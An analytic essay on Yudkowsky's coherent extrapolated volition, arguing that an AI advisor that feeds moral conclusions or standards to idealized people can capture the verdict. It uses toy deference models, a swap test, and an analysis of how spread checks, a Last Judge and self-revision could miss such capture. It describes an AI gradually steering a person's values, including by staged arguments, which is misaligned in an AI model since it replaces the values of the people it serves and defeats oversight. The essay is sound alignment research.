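# When a superintelligence supplies the moral conclusions of an idealized person

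## What does it mean to act on what a person would want if they knew more?

A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. The idea comes up when people ask what goal builders should give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if they could give it any goal. Following instructions to the letter is risky because people's requests often rest on mistakes. Some writers have therefore proposed that the AI work out what people would ask for if they weren't mistaken, and do that.

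In the simplest example, from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition is for box B.

Fred asked for box A only because he guessed that it held the diamond, so giving him box B, which does hold it, fulfills his wish even though it contradicts his request. If his mistaken belief were corrected, he would ask for box B without any change in what he wants. We can also predict that Fred would look back and regret getting box A but would have no complaint about box B. The helper adds only the knowledge of where the diamond is. The helper may think diamonds are vulgar and wish that Fred read more, but correcting Fred's belief about the boxes would not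 lead him to ask for a book, so a helper who gave him one would no longer be acting on his volition.

Most questions are harder than this. Yudkowsky next imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a "Friendly AI" (roughly, an AI with goals that are good for humanity) to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, not just one missing fact, and he would have to settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Today's Fred might not recognise the man he would become, and the different men he could become would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky still thinks that Fred's present wishes bear on the matter. For example, Fred would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

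An extrapolation procedure is the rule an AI needs to work out a person's extrapolated volition from the person as they are. Yudkowsky calls this a "dynamic". The AI starts with what it knows about Fred, perhaps a complete reading of his brain, adds other knowledge, such as which box holds the diamond, and estimates what Fred wants. Calling a process an extrapolation procedure does not make it one. Yudkowsky points out that one could give the same name to a process that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and decodes the waving of its leaves.

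Yudkowsky has two rough measures of how far an extrapolation has strayed. Spread is how far its possible results differ from one another. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and the outcome depends on things that nobody can compute, his volition about bananas has spread. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At short distance, Fred would agree as soon as someone told him, as with box B. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer looked obvious to him. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that a human helper should stop at short distance, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and too ready to interfere for someone else's good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky allows an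 AI to extrapolate further.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's actual proposal covers all of humanity. The AI is to act on what we would wish if we "knew more", as in the case of the boxes, and "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week on the problem, see a simpler way and prefer it. Yudkowsky adds "were more the people we wished we were" to deal with desires that a person disowns. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and the explanation is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. He would be horrified by the plan if he had less hatred in him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's medium-distance volition. "Had grown up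 farther together" means that the AI should model people as living among others, since someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

Other clauses govern what the AI does with the results. It should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", and leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. It should also act where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and settled preference in 10% of people might counter a slight and muddled one in 60%. Under "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", the AI counts only the desires that a person would want it to count, and Yudkowsky has the procedure settle which those are before it works out what the person wants. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

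More tentatively, he suggests that spread and distance should weaken an instruction to do something much more than they weaken a warning against it. If our remote future selves had an 80% chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake there is. On this scheme, a moral prohibition could carry weight even when the distance is large.

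*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on the reference website Arbital, words the proposal differently. A superintelligence would do what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, to the extent that most people changed in these ways would want the same things. This version defines the improved person's knowledge by what the AI knows, whereas the 2004 phrase didn't specify where the extra knowledge would come from.

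How much this matters depends on what counts as knowledge. In Arbital's example, a friend asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring lemonade, because your friend would want it if they knew what you know about the refrigerator. You may also have firm views on how much sugar your friend ought to drink, and "everything you know" might include those views, even though they are not knowledge about the refrigerator.

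### The ideal advisor

Philosophers had a similar theory of what is good for a person before anyone proposed it as a goal for an AI. Rosati (1995) used the name "Ideal Advisor" accounts for a group of views that Henry Sidgwick suggested and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed. On Railton's version, which Loeb (1995) quotes, a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make it worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete information about the facts and the laws of nature and reasons without fault.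 If Lonnie-Plus were in Lonnie's position, he would want himself to want clear liquids. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) places Yudkowsky's proposal in this family of theories.

Railton's account fits Yudkowsky's procedure imperfectly. In *Facts and values*, which first appeared in 1986, Railton (2003) discusses non-moral goodness, such as what makes a life good to lead, and sets moral value aside. Yudkowsky's procedure has to handle moral questions as well. Railton also holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the state of Lonnie's body and circumstances, and that the wish of Lonnie-Plus is only a sign of this. The wish can therefore mislead. In a footnote, Railton grants that giving someone all this information may disturb their psychology and so change the very wants one hoped to measure. He compares this problem to the way preference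 surveys affect the answers people give, and treats it as a reason for caution rather than scepticism.

### Who tells the idealized person what

Railton could leave open how Lonnie-Plus comes by his information, because nobody was going to compute him. An AI that runs an extrapolation procedure has to settle the point. There are two parties to keep apart. One is the AI. The other is the idealized person, the hypothetical improved version of someone whose verdict the procedure reports. The idealized person need never exist, since the AI only has to predict what he would say, but it cannot predict that without assuming something about what he has learned and from whom. Call the AI the advisor when it supplies him with facts, arguments or conclusions. (In Rosati's label the advisor is the person's own better-informed self, so the word has changed hands.)

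When a questioner asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky described changes one might make to an actual mind: inserting new knowledge, having the person sit down and think for a year, or letting them grow up for fifty years and seeing what they believe. The AI would approximate the outcome from a detailed model of the person. It has much more to do in some of these cases than in others. In a year of thought, Fred works with what he already has, and the AI supplies little except time. Fifty years of growing up require a world with teachers, books and friends, and the AI has to decide what that world contains. Inserting knowledge is the most direct change, because Fred gets the belief without doing anything to arrive at it.

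Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes two people who might want something different if they knew more. One wants revenge against the Capulet family, but might give it up after a long conversation about what revenge does to civilizations in the long run. The other campaigns to outlaw green shoes, believing he does so out of the goodness of his heart, but would change his mind if he saw a printout of his emotions and found bitterness there. These are ordinary ways to learn from a real friend. In an extrapolation, however, the AI chooses the conversation partner, writes what the partner says, and prepares the printout.

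The order in which Fred learns things may also matter. Railton supposes that a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on desire, could turn an ordinary person into a fully informed one. He admits that this works only if the order makes no difference in the end, which is a big "if". If the order does make a difference, Fred's year of thought could end in several ways, and his extrapolated volition has spread.

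### Facts, arguments and conclusions

In a moral example from the same Arbital page, a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI tells you that after some thought you would not want to eat cows. According to Arbital, you have then learned something true about whether it is right to eat them. Suppose Fred, who eats beef, receives this report. It may be honest, in that the idealized Fred really would say so. But it doesn't show how the idealized Fred came to his view, and the advisor could have brought him to it in quite different ways.

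The superintelligence could have told Fred that cows feel pain. This is a factual claim, like the claim that the diamond is in box B, and what Fred does with it depends on what he already cares about. He may give up beef at once if he can't bear to see an animal hurt, in which case the distance is short. But if he doesn't care about animals, he can believe the claim and go on eating beef.

The advisor might also argue that because pain matters in Fred, it matters in them. This requires more of Fred, since it takes him from something he accepts to something he does not yet accept, and he can resist that step. He might answer that his pain matters because he is a person and can dread it beforehand, and the advisor would then have to respond. Fred's own judgement still contributes to the conclusion, provided that the argument persuades him on its merits. Arbital would count only valid arguments,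 not those that "merely change our minds", and its extreme example of the latter is a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain.

The advisor could also have supplied the conclusion that eating cows is wrong. This is an evaluative claim, one about what is good, bad, right or wrong rather than about how things are. If Fred accepts it the way he accepted the location of the diamond, he has nothing left to judge. He does not have to care about cows or follow any reasoning about them, as long as he wants to avoid doing wrong and believes what he hears.

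Neither Railton nor Arbital lists moral conclusions among the things an idealized person should receive. Railton's idealized person, Lonnie-Plus, gets facts and laws of nature, and Arbital explains "increased knowledge" as knowledge of declarative facts and expected outcomes. But a person who knew everything the AI knew might still receive moral conclusions. On Arbital's theory, claims about right and wrong can be true or false, so an AI could count some of them as knowledge, and a designer who wanted the idealized person to know as much as possible would have no obvious reason to withhold them.

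If the idealized Fred rejects beef because the AI advisor told him that eating cows is wrong, the advisor's values may have determined his verdict without any input from his own. The procedure would still count the verdict as what Fred would want, attributing the AI's values to him. One might call this advisor capture.

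## How could an advisor's values come out as the person's own verdict?

### Taking the advisor's word

Fred could simply believe what the advisor tells him. This is full deference: he adopts a view because the advisor holds it, without judging the grounds himself. Philosophers who work on probability have an exact description of someone who does this. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the example of his local weather forecaster. If she puts the probability of rain at 60%, he does too, and he follows her in the same way on every other question about the weather. Adapting a term from Gaifman (1988), Elga says that he treats her as an expert. If P stands for the listener's probabilities and P′ for the advisor's, then for any claim H,

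P(H | the advisor has P′) = P′(H).

The left side is the probability the listener gives H after learning the advisor's opinions. The right side is the probability the advisor gives H. The listener's earlier opinion of H does not appear on the right side, so it has no effect on his final opinion.

The same reasoning that applied to rain applies to the claim that eating cows is wrong. If Fred treats the advisor as an expert on value, and the advisor is 95% sure of this claim, Fred becomes 95% sure of it too. So would anyone else who treated the advisor this way, whether he had campaigned against slaughterhouses all his life or owned one. If Fred wants to avoid doing wrong, he gives up beef, and the procedure records this as his verdict. Fred adopts whatever view the advisor reports, so the procedure's output is the advisor's report.

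Fred did have an opinion before the conversation, but it was in effect a guess about what the advisor would say. The rule implies that his earlier probability must equal the average of the reports he expected, weighted by how likely he thought each one was. Say he thought there was a 10% chance that the advisor would be 95% sure that eating cows is wrong, and a 90% chance that it would be only 5% sure. His own probability then had to be 14%. He drops that guess when he hears the answer, so his values can affect the result only if the advisor's report is itself a forecast of the verdict he would reach on his own.

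The listener might hear the expert's opinions one claim at a time or all at once, which Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* calls local and global deference. The two are not quite equivalent. Gaifman found an exception with three possibilities arranged in a circle. Whichever one is actual, the expert divides its belief equally between that one and the next. A listener who finds all three equally likely can match the expert on any single claim. But if he hears all of the expert's opinions together, he can work out which possibility is actual, and he is then certain of something that the expert only half believes. Gallow proves that local and global deference differ only for experts built on this pattern. So it makes no practical difference to Fred whether the advisor answers his moral questions one by one or gives him its whole moral outlook.

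Gaifman's expert is unsure which opinions it has. More generally, many experts are not certain that they deserve deference, and *Deference done better* says the usual rules break down for them. It proposes instead that you defer to someone if, for any decision, you would rather use their opinions than your own. On ordinary questions, this kind of deference doesn't change a person's goals. Fred can use the forecaster's opinion about rain to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and it is still up to him how much he minds getting wet. But if the advisor's opinions are about what is good and bad, the advisor is also telling him how much he ought to mind.

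### Information and judgment

Elga says he defers to the forecaster's information, because she knows everything he knows about the weather and more. He also defers to her judgment, which is the way she forms opinions from that information. A drunk forecaster may misread excellent data. A sober one may be missing something, such as the fact that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. In that case he should adopt the opinion she would have if she knew about the seeding, which he calls treating her as a guru.

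A superintelligent advisor with a complete reading of Fred's brain knows everything Fred knows, so he has no secret of this kind to correct for. He also has good reason to defer to its information about cows, but its judgment about their value is a separate matter. Two advisors could know the same facts about a cow's nervous system, agree about what the animal feels, and still disagree completely about how much those feelings count. If Fred reasons that the advisor is probably right about whether to eat cows because it knows far more about them than he does, he is deferring to its judgment because of its information. Elga offers no general way to rate an advisor's judgment because he thinks the right method depends on the subject, and one that works for dentists may not work for math professors.

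Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude she was crazy. He adds that even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you should have some doubt about your own ability to recognise good advisors.

The idealized Fred may get no chance to be this careful. If he knows everything the AI knows, as in Arbital's wording, he may receive its moral conclusions along with the facts. He would then hold those conclusions whether or not the real Fred would have trusted the AI. An extrapolated person can therefore defer fully to the AI because of how the builders wrote the procedure, even if the real person is a skeptic.

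### Moving part of the way

Suppose instead that the builders leave Fred free to disagree, and he gives the advisor's opinion only some weight. In this invented example, concern for cows is measured on a scale from 0 (cows don't matter) to 100 (they matter as much as people). Fred starts at 20, and the advisor is at 90. After each conversation, Fred moves a fifth of the way from his current position to the advisor's, and the advisor never moves. This is a simple case of the averaging model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974.

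The first conversation takes Fred from 20 to 34, and the second takes him to 45.2. He passes 55, the midpoint between his old view and the advisor's, during the fourth. Each conversation leaves four fifths of the remaining gap, so after n conversations the gap is 70 × 0.8ⁿ. After ten conversations, the gap is about 7.5 and Fred is at about 82.5.

Fred never moved more than a fifth of the way at once, and he may well think of himself as hard to persuade. Greater caution would only slow him down. If he moved a fiftieth of the way each time, he would need about 110 conversations to get as far. Few friends would have that many, but an extrapolation could easily include them. Even the extra week of thought that Yudkowsky gives the person with the ropes and sticks would be long enough, at about 16 conversations a day.

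Fred ends up so close to the advisor because only he moves. If the advisor also moved a fifth of the way towards him each time, they would meet at 55. But an AI that already has a complete model of Fred learns nothing from hearing his opinion. If its values are fixed as well, nothing in the conversation would lead it to move.

### The swap test

One can find out whose values a verdict follows by changing the advisor while keeping the person fixed, then changing the person while keeping the advisor fixed. This swap test takes four runs of ten conversations each in the averaging model.

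| | Advisor at 90 | Advisor at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Person starts at 20 | 82.5 | 11.1 |
| Person starts at 80 | 88.9 | 17.5 |

Within a column, only the person's starting view changes, and two people who began 60 points apart end about 6 points apart. Within a row, only the advisor's view changes, and moving it from 90 to 10 moves Fred's verdict by about 71 points. After ten conversations, the verdict is a weighted average of the person's starting view (about 11%) and the advisor's view (about 89%). If the person deferred fully, the weights would be 0% and 100%.

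The swap should change only the advisor's values. If we replaced an advisor who knew that the diamond was in box B with one who thought it was in box A, Fred's choice would change because of the advisor's information, not its values. A fair test uses two advisors who both know where the diamond is, one who loves diamonds and one who thinks them vulgar. Both tell Fred the truth about the boxes, and he picks box B either way. If we keep the advisor but replace Fred with someone who can't stand the sight of diamonds, this person hears the same fact and asks for box A, so the verdict depends on the person, as it should in an extrapolation.

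The test also defines advisor capture. A verdict is captured to the extent that it changes with the advisor's values but not with the person's. Builders might also use the test as a safeguard, but they would have to work out what counts as changing only an advisor's values when those values are not a single number on a scale.

### What the averaging model leaves out

In the model, Fred is easier to sway than a sensible person would be. If the advisor says 90 on Monday and 90 again on Tuesday, Fred learns nothing new on Tuesday and has no reason to move again. Moving ten times makes sense only if the advisor offers something new in each conversation, such as another argument, because otherwise Fred is counting one opinion ten times.

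Elga argues that if you think someone is as good as you are at judging a question, you should give their assessment the same weight as your own. On the simplest reading, a Fred who regarded the advisor as his equal would count its opinion once and stop at 55, halfway between his 20 and the advisor's 90. A stubborn Fred might end up in the same place. If his old convictions pull him back towards 20 after each conversation as strongly as the advisor pulls him towards 90, he settles at 55 however long they talk. Neither Fred fully adopts the advisor's view, but half of what the procedure reports as his own verdict would still come from the advisor, which is a lot for a procedure that is supposed to find out what he wants.

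Fred might also trust the advisor less after it says something outlandish, as Elga would with the eggplants. Suppose he ignores any opinion more than 40 points away from his own. An advisor that says 90 then has no effect on him while he is at 20, so his distrust protects his values. Someone who starts at 80 still moves to 88.9. The verdicts now depend heavily on where people begin.

But it protects him only from a blunt advisor. A more patient one could first argue that concern for cows should be at least 55, which is within Fred's range. After nine conversations he is just past 50. The advisor can then argue for 90, which is now within his range too, and ten more conversations bring him to about 86. The advisor hasn't had to say anything it doesn't believe, because it thinks the right number is higher than 55 and so agrees that it is "at least 55".

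A larger omission is that the model treats the advisor's opinion as a force and ignores reasons. A real Fred might find a flaw in an argument and not move at all, or hear a very good one and move the whole way at once. If the arguments persuade him on their merits, it is much less clear that his verdict belongs to the advisor, even though it ends up close to the advisor's. The swap test applies here too. If an advisor at 90 and an advisor at 10 could each persuade Fred with arguments he finds excellent, then the quality of the arguments, as he judges it, doesn't determine where he ends up.

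### Changing the standards a person judges by

An advisor can also change Fred's verdict about cows without expressing a view about cows. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that Fred's concern for a creature depends on whether it can suffer and whether it belongs to his community. Cows score 100 for suffering and 0 for belonging. Fred gives suffering a weight of 20%, so his concern for cows comes to 20. Over several months, the advisor uses examples involving only people to persuade him that suffering deserves a weight of 90%. When Fred later considers cows, he applies his own standard and his concern comes to 90.

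In this case Fred does judge the grounds himself. He could explain every step from his standard to his conclusion, and his conversations contain no advice about cows. But the advisor had already influenced the standard, which Fred will also use for hens, fish and people in distant countries. An advisor that wanted to change his mind about all of these would save effort by influencing the standard.

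Some parts of Yudkowsky's proposal would amplify this effect. The procedure is meant to count only the desires a person would want counted. If the advisor persuades Fred that loyalty to his own community is a prejudice, Fred will want the AI to leave his loyalty out, and it will. The remaining desires then produce a verdict closer to the advisor's. The procedure was supposed to let Fred become more the person he wishes he were, but it has used a wish he got from the advisor.

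The procedure can also revise itself. Yudkowsky doesn't expect programmers to get it exactly right the first time. He hopes to build a first version that works well enough to determine what procedure people would want instead, and then to let that procedure replace it. He describes this as an escape hatch. "If we scream, the rules change," he writes, and if we would predictably scream later, they change now. But this safeguard depends on the extrapolated people still recognising mistakes, because the AI has to predict what they would object to. If they got their standards from the advisor, they will not object to rules that suit the advisor, and the revised procedure may give it even more influence.

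Yudkowsky grants that different first versions may settle into different final procedures, each the best by its own criterion. He is content with this as long as we end up in what he calls "a Nice Place to Live". He is thinking of the programmers' choices, but if an AI educates the people it extrapolates, its values could equally decide which final procedure they settle into.

Arbital discusses a proposal to ask the AI to predict what civilizations will think in a thousand years, and then to act on that prediction. One of Arbital's objections is that the AI would itself affect what those civilizations came to think. The same objection applies inside an extrapolation if the AI chooses the teachers and the arguments.

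### An honest advisor can do this too

The advisor doesn't have to lie or want power over anyone. In the averaging model, Fred ends at 82.5 whether the advisor says 90 to manipulate him or because it sincerely believes it. An AI whose training left it with a mistaken view of cows would pass the mistake on by answering truthfully. If it were also kind and patient with Fred, he would probably trust it more.

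The same danger exists for ordinary factual questions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns that blind deference to AI systems that outperform human experts, for example at analysing medical scans, could make people rely too much on systems with biases or hidden errors. If an AI misreads a scan, a surgeon may later find that the tumour isn't there. The claim that eating cows is wrong can't be checked this way. The closest thing to a check is the moral judgment of thoughtful people, which the idealized person was supposed to provide. If the advisor has already shaped that judgment, the idealized person's agreement is not independent evidence that the advisor was right.

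The advisor might also be right. Perhaps 90 is the correct value for cows, and Fred would be a better man for believing it. By the swap test, his verdict would still count as captured, because an advisor who put cows at 10 would have led him to 11. It could still be a good verdict, but we could not learn from it what Fred wants.

### Why the result looks like the person's own

Suppose someone inspects the result of Fred's extrapolation and learns that the idealized Fred cares a great deal about cows, has thought about the question for years, endorses his conclusion and can defend it. They would learn the same things if he had reached that conclusion on his own. To tell the difference, they would need to know what he would have concluded with another advisor, and a record of one extrapolation doesn't contain that. Asking Fred may not help, because people can be wrong about what changed their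 minds. Experiments can measure how often people notice such influence.

The proposal also gets its authority from the endorsement. When Yudkowsky asks himself what he should care about, he says that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster, and so on, "and call it the right answer". When people ask why they should care about extrapolated volition, he replies that any alternative they propose was produced by a human brain, and that his procedure passes through human brains too, including their moral arguments and emotions. But a captured verdict also passes through a human brain. Fred's brain produces the statement that cows matter, and with the other advisor it would have produced the statement that they don't. So the verdict must depend on what was already in the person's brain, as well as pass through it.

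Extending the procedure to all of humanity makes capture harder to see. Yudkowsky wants the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. If everyone in the world had ten conversations with the advisor at 90, they would all end up between about 80 and 91, including people who had started at 0. An AI that measured agreement would find near unanimity about cows and would have grounds to act with confidence, although the agreement came from everyone having had the same advisor.

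One of Yudkowsky's precautions would fail for the same reason. He wants a young AI to stop guessing and call a programmer, or shut itself down in an orderly way, if the extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradict each other too much. This is sensible when the procedure gives scattered answers, but capture reduces the spread, so an AI that watched for a large spread would have no reason to stop.

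Yudkowsky also considers appointing a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He isn't sure this will be necessary, and he worries about giving the past a veto over the future. Someone from the America of 1800 would be horrified by much of the America of 2000, and he thinks something about our own future is certain to horrify us, however well things go. A good judge would therefore have to accept that a good outcome might seem repellent. But the judge's horror could mean either that humanity had learned something or that the AI had replaced humanity's values with its own. The judge would have trouble telling which by looking at the outcome, since the difference lies in how the extrapolated people came to want it.

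Yudkowsky says one philosophical advantage of his proposal is that humanity never turns its destiny over to an "external god, even a humane external god". He adds that such a god would be better than being dead, and he keeps "Applied Theology" in reserve in case extrapolated volition doesn't work out. Builders who chose that fallback would at least know that they were handing the future to a mind with its own values, and they could ask beforehand whether those values were good. If they used a captured extrapolation, they would also be handing over the future, but they would believe that humanity was still deciding.

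## In what sense is the procedure circular?

A natural complaint about advisor capture is that it makes the procedure circular, because the AI finds out what is good by asking a person who found out from the AI. People who say this may mean that the procedure rests on an empty definition. They may mean that it has no workable order of steps, because the AI needs the person's answer before it can give the advice that produces the answer. Or they may worry that the person can test the advisor only with judgment that the advisor has shaped. A procedure could have any one of these faults without the others.

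### Defining "good" by a person who knows what is good

An ideal observer is a hypothetical judge with full information and, usually, other merits such as impartiality. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall 2006) discusses theories on which an action is right because such a judge would approve of it, rather than the judge approving because the action is already right. Arbital similarly identifies what is right, for each person at a given moment, with the result of extrapolating that person's volition.

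Suppose we define the good as what Fred would want if he were fully informed, and we count knowing what is good as part of being informed. The good is then what Fred would want if he knew what was good. If Fred wants whatever he believes is good, any list of good things satisfies this definition. He will want to spare cows if we tell him that sparing them is good, and to eat them if we tell him that eating them is good. A list with either item matches what Fred would want if he believed it, so we can't use the definition to determine which list is correct.

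Roderick Firth avoided this circularity in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), perhaps the best-known defence of an ideal observer theory. His observer knows every non-ethical fact, can imagine everything vividly, has no personal stake or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth excluded ethical facts from its knowledge because he wanted to explain them by the observer's reactions. If the observer already knew them, the explanation would rely on the facts it was meant to explain. On Firth's theory, the observer knows what a cow feels and what would happen to farmers if people stopped eating beef, and whether eating beef is wrong depends on how it reacts to such facts.

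A comparison from Arbital helps show what goes wrong without the limit. You could learn the number of grains of sand on a beach by asking a superintelligence what number your brain would arrive at if it knew everything the superintelligence knew and thought very quickly. The superintelligence could count the grains and give your brain the total without harm, because the number of grains doesn't depend on what your brain concludes. But on Arbital's theory, what is right for Fred just is the result of extrapolating him. If an AI gave Fred the answer at the start, either it got the answer by extrapolating him without it, in which case giving it to him adds nothing, or it got the answer from somewhere other than Fred.

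The circular definition is also suspiciously easy to agree with. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness can't be the same thing as, say, what an informed person would want, because we can always sensibly ask whether what that person wants is good. Arbital replies that such an identity could be true and still take a lot of thought to see. But if being informed includes knowing what is good, the identity takes no thought to see, because someone who knows what is good and wants it obviously wants what is good.

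Crispin Wright asks for more than Firth does. He wants to know when people's judgments settle a fact and when they only report it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes his account, which starts with colour. Perhaps a thing is red if an attentive person with normal eyesight would judge it red at noon on a cloudy summer day. Wright requires these conditions to have real content, so they can't just be "whatever circumstances would lead her to get the colour right". That would guarantee that judgment matches fact for any property, including ones that nobody thinks our judgments create. He also requires that the conditions not assume any fact about the object's colour, since her judgment has to settle those facts.

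Wright then tries the same approach on the judgment that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. The judge should examine Jones's motives and the consequences he could foresee, make no mistakes of logic or non-moral fact, and pay full attention. But a callous judge could do all this and see nothing wrong with the remark. So Wright adds that the judge must be morally suitable, with the right principles or sentiments, and this condition fails both demands. We can't say who is morally suitable without relying on moral facts, and a morally suitable judge will get the answer right whether or not her judgment is what makes it right. Wright concludes that moral qualities are unlike colours, because who is fit to judge them is partly a moral question. Kawall considers a formulation in which the observer is virtuous as well as omniscient, but this raises the same difficulty unless one can explain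 virtue without mentioning right and wrong.

An extrapolation procedure can avoid this circularity by not requiring Fred to be morally suitable. It can take him as he is, correct his factual mistakes, give him time to think and report what he wants. A callous Fred may then reach a callous verdict. Yudkowsky accepts this risk for humanity as a whole. He imagines that only 20% of people care about being nice, and that the other 80% vote to let anyone with computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He calls an outcome of this kind a real possibility, but still thinks that people who would tamper with the procedure to get the right result may as well abandon it.

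A more cautious designer may want to tell Fred that cruelty is wrong before asking him what he wants. This amounts to making Fred morally suitable, which raises Wright's problem again, because the designer or the AI has to decide what a morally suitable person believes.

Wright also faces a problem about a chameleon in a dark room. It is red and sitting on a green carpet, but it turns green when you turn on the light. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright avoids the problem by claiming only that, once the light is on, the chameleon is green if and only if a good observer judges it green. He makes no claim about its colour in the dark. An extrapolation can't avoid the problem this way, because its purpose is to tell us something about Fred as he is, before any education. If the education would change what he cares about, the verdict may be true only of the educated Fred.

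Arbital defines what is right by the values of the person as he actually is. If Fred took a pill that made him want to kill people, killing people would not become right; he would just want something that isn't right. But someone still has to decide which parts of Fred's education help him see what is right, like turning on the light, and which only change what he wants, like taking the pill. Accepting a moral conclusion on the advisor's word looks a lot like taking the pill.

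Builders can run Yudkowsky's procedure without claiming that it defines goodness, so he could say that a faulty definition is no problem for him. He wrote in 2004 that the procedure's output would have "no moral authority". But the builders still need a question that the AI can answer, and he wants approximating the answer to be a matter of simple fact. What Fred would say after a year with a good library is such a fact, even if it is hard to predict. But somebody would have to settle what is good before it could be a simple fact what Fred would say if he knew what was good.

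### Asking a wiser self what wisdom is

Samantha Atkins, one of Yudkowsky's correspondents, suggested that a rare individual's vision might be a much better goal than the collective one, and might even be what most people would want once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky asked how the AI could know what "better" or "wiser" meant, if not by looking at the judgment of the person using the words. He made up the word "flongy" to explain the problem. You can't ask which definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, because the AI would have to make you flongier to find out, and it can't do that without the definition.

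Trying out a definition to see whether it holds up wouldn't help, because each definition can produce a person who endorses it. If "flongy" means musical, the AI makes you more musical, and a more musical version of you may well like that definition. If it means stubborn, a more stubborn version of you may refuse to consider any other. Yudkowsky compares an extrapolation to a mountain climb that has to begin in the foothills of your current self. He says your volition can't "reach down like a skyhook", an imaginary hook hanging from the sky, and lift the extrapolation up.

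Unlike flonginess, wisdom is something Fred already has some idea of. The AI can work out which definition of wisdom he would choose if he knew more and thought faster, since it doesn't need a definition of wisdom to give him a fact or more time. It can then make him wiser by that definition, ask the wiser Fred for a better one, and repeat this while keeping track of how far each new version is from the original Fred. Yudkowsky's rule is that the order of evaluation can't be recursive but "can iterate into a steady state".

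Similarly, if you tell a spreadsheet cell to contain half of itself plus 10, the program will normally report a circular reference. If each cell in a column instead contains half of the cell above plus 10, the numbers approach 20 whatever you typed at the top. If each cell merely copies the one above, the whole column contains whatever you typed. Both columns reach a steady state, but only the second column's depends on the first entry. So if Fred's definitions of wisdom stop changing, we know that they are stable but not that they came from him.

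An advisor that supplies moral conclusions can make the procedure circular at its first step, which asks what the person would think if they knew more. If "knew more" includes knowing what is good, the AI can take that step only by supplying an answer about what is good, most likely its own. Every later step then starts from that answer.

Yudkowsky raises a related worry in his reply to someone who asked what happens if a person disagrees with the output. He thinks nobody has a duty to change their opinion to match it. He also guesses that people would be worse off if the AI argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. If they only consulted their extrapolated volitions, they might one day ask a question and get the answer, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." He describes his own way of working on moral questions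 as chipping away at them and waiting for a good idea, and he wants the AI to extrapolate that process. If people only looked up the result, the AI would have no such process to extrapolate.

He was thinking of living people, and his remedy was an AI that would "shut up and help". But an idealized person can get into the same position. If the idealized Fred asks the advisor about cows, and it answers by predicting what he will conclude, the advisor is predicting the conclusion of someone who is waiting to hear that prediction.

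### An advisor that forecasts the verdict

This advisor only tries to tell Fred what view he will end up holding, unlike the one in the averaging model, which has a fixed view of its own to press on him. But Fred takes the forecast into account, and that can change the view he ends up holding. Yudkowsky noticed a similar loop in his own proposal. The AI predicts what people will come to value, but its output is one of the main forces shaping their future. In 2004 he was still thinking about how to order the steps to avoid an infinite recursion.

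A small model, with invented numbers again, shows when the loop does harm. Let h be Fred's own judgment about cows, on the same scale from 0 to 100. This is what he would conclude if he heard no forecast. Let w be the weight he gives the forecast, from 0 if he ignores it to 1 if he defers completely. Let b be the forecast's error, so that an advisor with b = 2 always names a number 2 points above Fred's final verdict. If the verdict is v, the advisor says v + b, and Fred combines this with his own judgment:

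v = (1 − w)h + w(v + b).

The verdict is on both sides because the forecast affects the thing it forecasts. As long as w is below 1, exactly one verdict is consistent with this:

v = h + wb/(1 − w).

If Fred's own judgment is 20, the results are as follows.

| Weight on the forecast (w) | Error multiplied by | Verdict if the forecast is exact | Verdict if the forecast is 2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
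| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 20 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 20 | 58 |
| 1 | undefined | any number | none |

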